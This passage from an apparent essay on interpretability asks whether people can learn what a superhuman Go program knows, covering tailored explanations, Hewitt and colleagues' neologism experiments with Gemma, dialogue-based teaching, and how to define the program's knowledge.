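
The user also has to know what to ask, as Adam Shimi pointed out in the discussion. Before 2022, a player with such a system could have asked how KataGo judges rings, but had no reason to. The answers would also be hard to check. A user can compare a claim about who is winning with KataGo's own estimate, but can't check an explanation this way because KataGo has no stated principles to compare it with.

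Nisan also asked whether someone could compress the bot's knowledge into a one-year training programme for professionals. The teachers could leave out information that isn't knowledge and express the rest in human concepts. A professional who studied eight hours a day for 300 days, at five minutes per position, would see 28,800 positions. AlphaGo Zero trained on 4.9 million games, so the course would have to consist of ideas that professionals could learn from a few examples and apply to many positions. It is mildly encouraging that the chess grandmasters whom Schut and colleagues taught found more of AlphaZero's moves after only 12 to 16 examples each.

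Jacob Pfau asked whether the explanation has to suit everyone. Let *R(M, L, E)* be how well an explanation *E* conveys the knowledge of a model *M* to a learner *L*. Choosing the best single explanation for a group of learners can never do better, on average, than choosing the best one for each:

$$\max_{E}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{L}\ R(M,L,E)\;\;\le\;\;\operatorname*{mean}_{L}\ \max_{E}\ R(M,L,E)$$

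Suppose one explanation of the early 3-3 invasion scores 9 with a professional and 2 with a beginner, while another scores 3 and 8. Either one alone averages 5.5, but giving each learner the better one averages 8.5. Pfau thought a single explanation that worked for everyone was nearly impossible, and that fitting explanations to learners would require better models of how people learn. One suggestion was to find the point in training when the bot began to play a better move than a professional would, and show the professional the games from which it learned the move. Filan agreed that explanations fitted to the learner could meet the challenge.

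### New words for a program's concepts

Nisan's course relies on human concepts, which may not be enough. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines categorize the world differently and need new shared words for each other's concepts. They suggest that AlphaGo may have chosen move 37 using a general concept that people don't yet understand. No one has shown that it did, so the example illustrates their proposal but is not evidence for it.

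They argue that a good word is neither too detailed nor too broad. A full record of a network's calculations applies to only one position, while saying that AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position is too vague to guide anyone's play. A new word also reminds researchers that a machine's concept probably differs from the nearest human one.

Hewitt and his co-authors accept that people may be able to describe any new concept in the words they already have, but say that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine with other ideas. A Go teacher could say "a threat to capture a group that has one liberty left" instead of "atari", but a discussion of several ataris would soon become hard to follow. This is a good reason to invent words, but it means that they make concepts easier to discuss, not that concepts can't be explained without them.

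They tried the idea on Gemma, a small language model from Google. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. They added a new word and trained only its numbers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. To capture what Gemma rates as a good answer, they had it write and score several answers to each request, then trained the word on the difference between the best and the worst. When they used the word to ask for extremely good answers, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The gap may be small because Gemma gives most answers a 4. From one sample, they noted that the answers Gemma rates highly are effusive and use rich language, which reveals little new about an unfamiliar mind.

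In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma to describe its new words in English. They tested each description by putting it into a request in place of the word. Across seven simple concepts, the new words closed 92 per cent of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples, and the descriptions closed 83 per cent. But the description was less accurate for a word that makes Gemma use "like" very often. It closed only 32 per cent of the gap, while the word closed all of it.

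Researchers could use the same test with a language model that plays Go. They would train a new word on moves that seem to share an idea, ask the model to describe it, and check whether the description leads the model to the same moves. This would catch many explanations that merely sound good.

But a description can pass the test without meaning anything to a person. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that makes it answer in one sentence. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. An English speaker would not guess that "lack" means "brief". A Go program's explanation could similarly improve another program's play but be useless to a student, so researchers would have to test it on people as well.

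### Teaching through dialogue

A student who doesn't understand a new word can ask about it. The chess tutor that Kim and colleagues imagine is an example of what they call agentic interpretability, in which a language model adapts its explanations to the user as the conversation goes on. This is close to what Pfau meant by fitting explanations to the learner.

They propose testing the student by prediction. The student says whether the concept applies in new positions, and researchers compare the answers with the program's. This is much easier than predicting every move, because the student needs to match the program on only one concept. The researchers in the grandmaster experiment could have included such a test, since they had a formula for how strongly each concept was present, but they tested only whether players found the right moves. If researchers can't get the program's answer,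 they can check whether the student's playing strength improves.

Kim and colleagues do not expect dialogue to reveal everything. They say it is an inefficient way to reach a complete explanation and could miss important behaviour, particularly if a model is deceptive. Even a cooperative model may not know why it behaves as it does, just as native speakers can speak correctly without being able to teach grammar. They suggest that the person and the model could work out some of the reasons together by discussing hypothetical cases. Researchers could also alter the model's internal activity during the conversation to see whether its explanations still fit.

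*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that interpretations reached through such varied conversations are hard to reproduce, and that a model's explanations of itself can introduce new errors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and suggest ending each conversation with a written summary that others can check.

These problems matter less for teaching Go than for finding out what KataGo knows. Human teachers also give different lessons to different students, and any lesson that improves a student's play is useful. A researcher, however, might get two different accounts from two conversations, both helpful to students, and would still need evidence from inside the network to tell which one describes KataGo.

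### Versions with a definite answer

If telling means handing over a complete record, everything KataGo knows can already be told, because anyone can download its network. But a person could not take in such a record. Reading Leela Zero's 47 million numbers aloud at one per second would take about 18 months, and hearing them would not improve the listener's play.

Someone could write an equally strong program without copying the numbers if they were allowed to train it, since KataGo itself surpassed earlier programs after starting from random play. One commenter would rule out training, and nobody has written a superhuman Go program without it. Predicting how a program will respond to a new strategy also has a clear standard of success, as does Nisan's one-year course. Researchers could give the course to half of a group of professionals, let the others study with KataGo as usual, and compare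 the two groups' results a year later.

Whether people could ever be told *everything* a program knows depends on what counts as knowing, which experiments cannot settle. Ngo compared the task to turning an athlete's ingrained instincts into a set of statements. If "know" covers whatever makes a program play well, its knowledge probably includes many small weights that no one could use even if they had them all. If it covers only what someone could state as an idea, then everything the program knows can be told, but only because the definition excludes the rest. The choice of definition would not change how much stronger a professional became by taking Nisan's course.
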